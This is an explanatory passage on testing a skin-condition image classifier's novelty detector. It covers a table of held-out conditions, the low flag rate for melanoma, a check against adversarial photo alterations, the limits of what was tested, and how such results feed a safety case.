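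The report should give a result for every held-out condition. In this example, the classifier labels 90% of photos from the training classes correctly, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of them. The tester has 100 photos of each held-out condition:

| Held-out condition | Similarity | Labeled correctly when absent | Flagged when novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Near | 22% | 31% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Near | 35% | 44% |
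| Psoriasis | Near | 41% | 38% |
| Warts | Far | 68% | 84% |
| Vitiligo | Far | 74% | 92% |
| Alopecia areata | Far | 81% | 95% |

The detector flags 64% of the photos on average, but only 31 of the 100 melanomas. The classifier labels 58 of the 69 missed melanomas as moles. Melanoma is therefore both the condition the detector flags least often and the one for which a mistake does the most harm. With 100 photos, the margin of error on the 31% is about 9 points, so chance can't explain the difference from the far conditions. The tester should also report which wrong labels the classifier gives, because labelling a melanoma as a mole is much more dangerous than labelling it as another cancer.

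If anyone could gain from a wrong answer, the tester also searches for small alterations to photos of the held-out conditions that make them seem familiar to the classifier or produce a chosen label. Suppose these alterations reduce the share of photos flagged from 31% to 4% for melanoma and from 92% to 20% for vitiligo. The good result for vitiligo then holds only for unaltered photos. The report should name the attack and give the size of the alterations.

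Finally, the tester states what remains untested. This includes the eight absent and ten novel conditions on the doctors' list, because the six held-out conditions only stood in for them. Public photos of some of the untested conditions may exist, but a detector might react to the different cameras instead of the conditions. The test also doesn't directly measure performance on conditions that nobody listed or, if all the photos came from one clinic, on patients elsewhere. The final classifier, trained on all 42 conditions, also differs slightly from the versions that the tester measured.

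Hodge and colleagues describe how such results become part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Independent testers should run the tests, and the argument holds only inside the operational design domain. If melanoma were missing from the classifier's training data, the results would support using it only to suggest which patients to see first, with doctors still examining every suspicious spot. They wouldn't support letting the classifier clear a mole without a doctor's examination.
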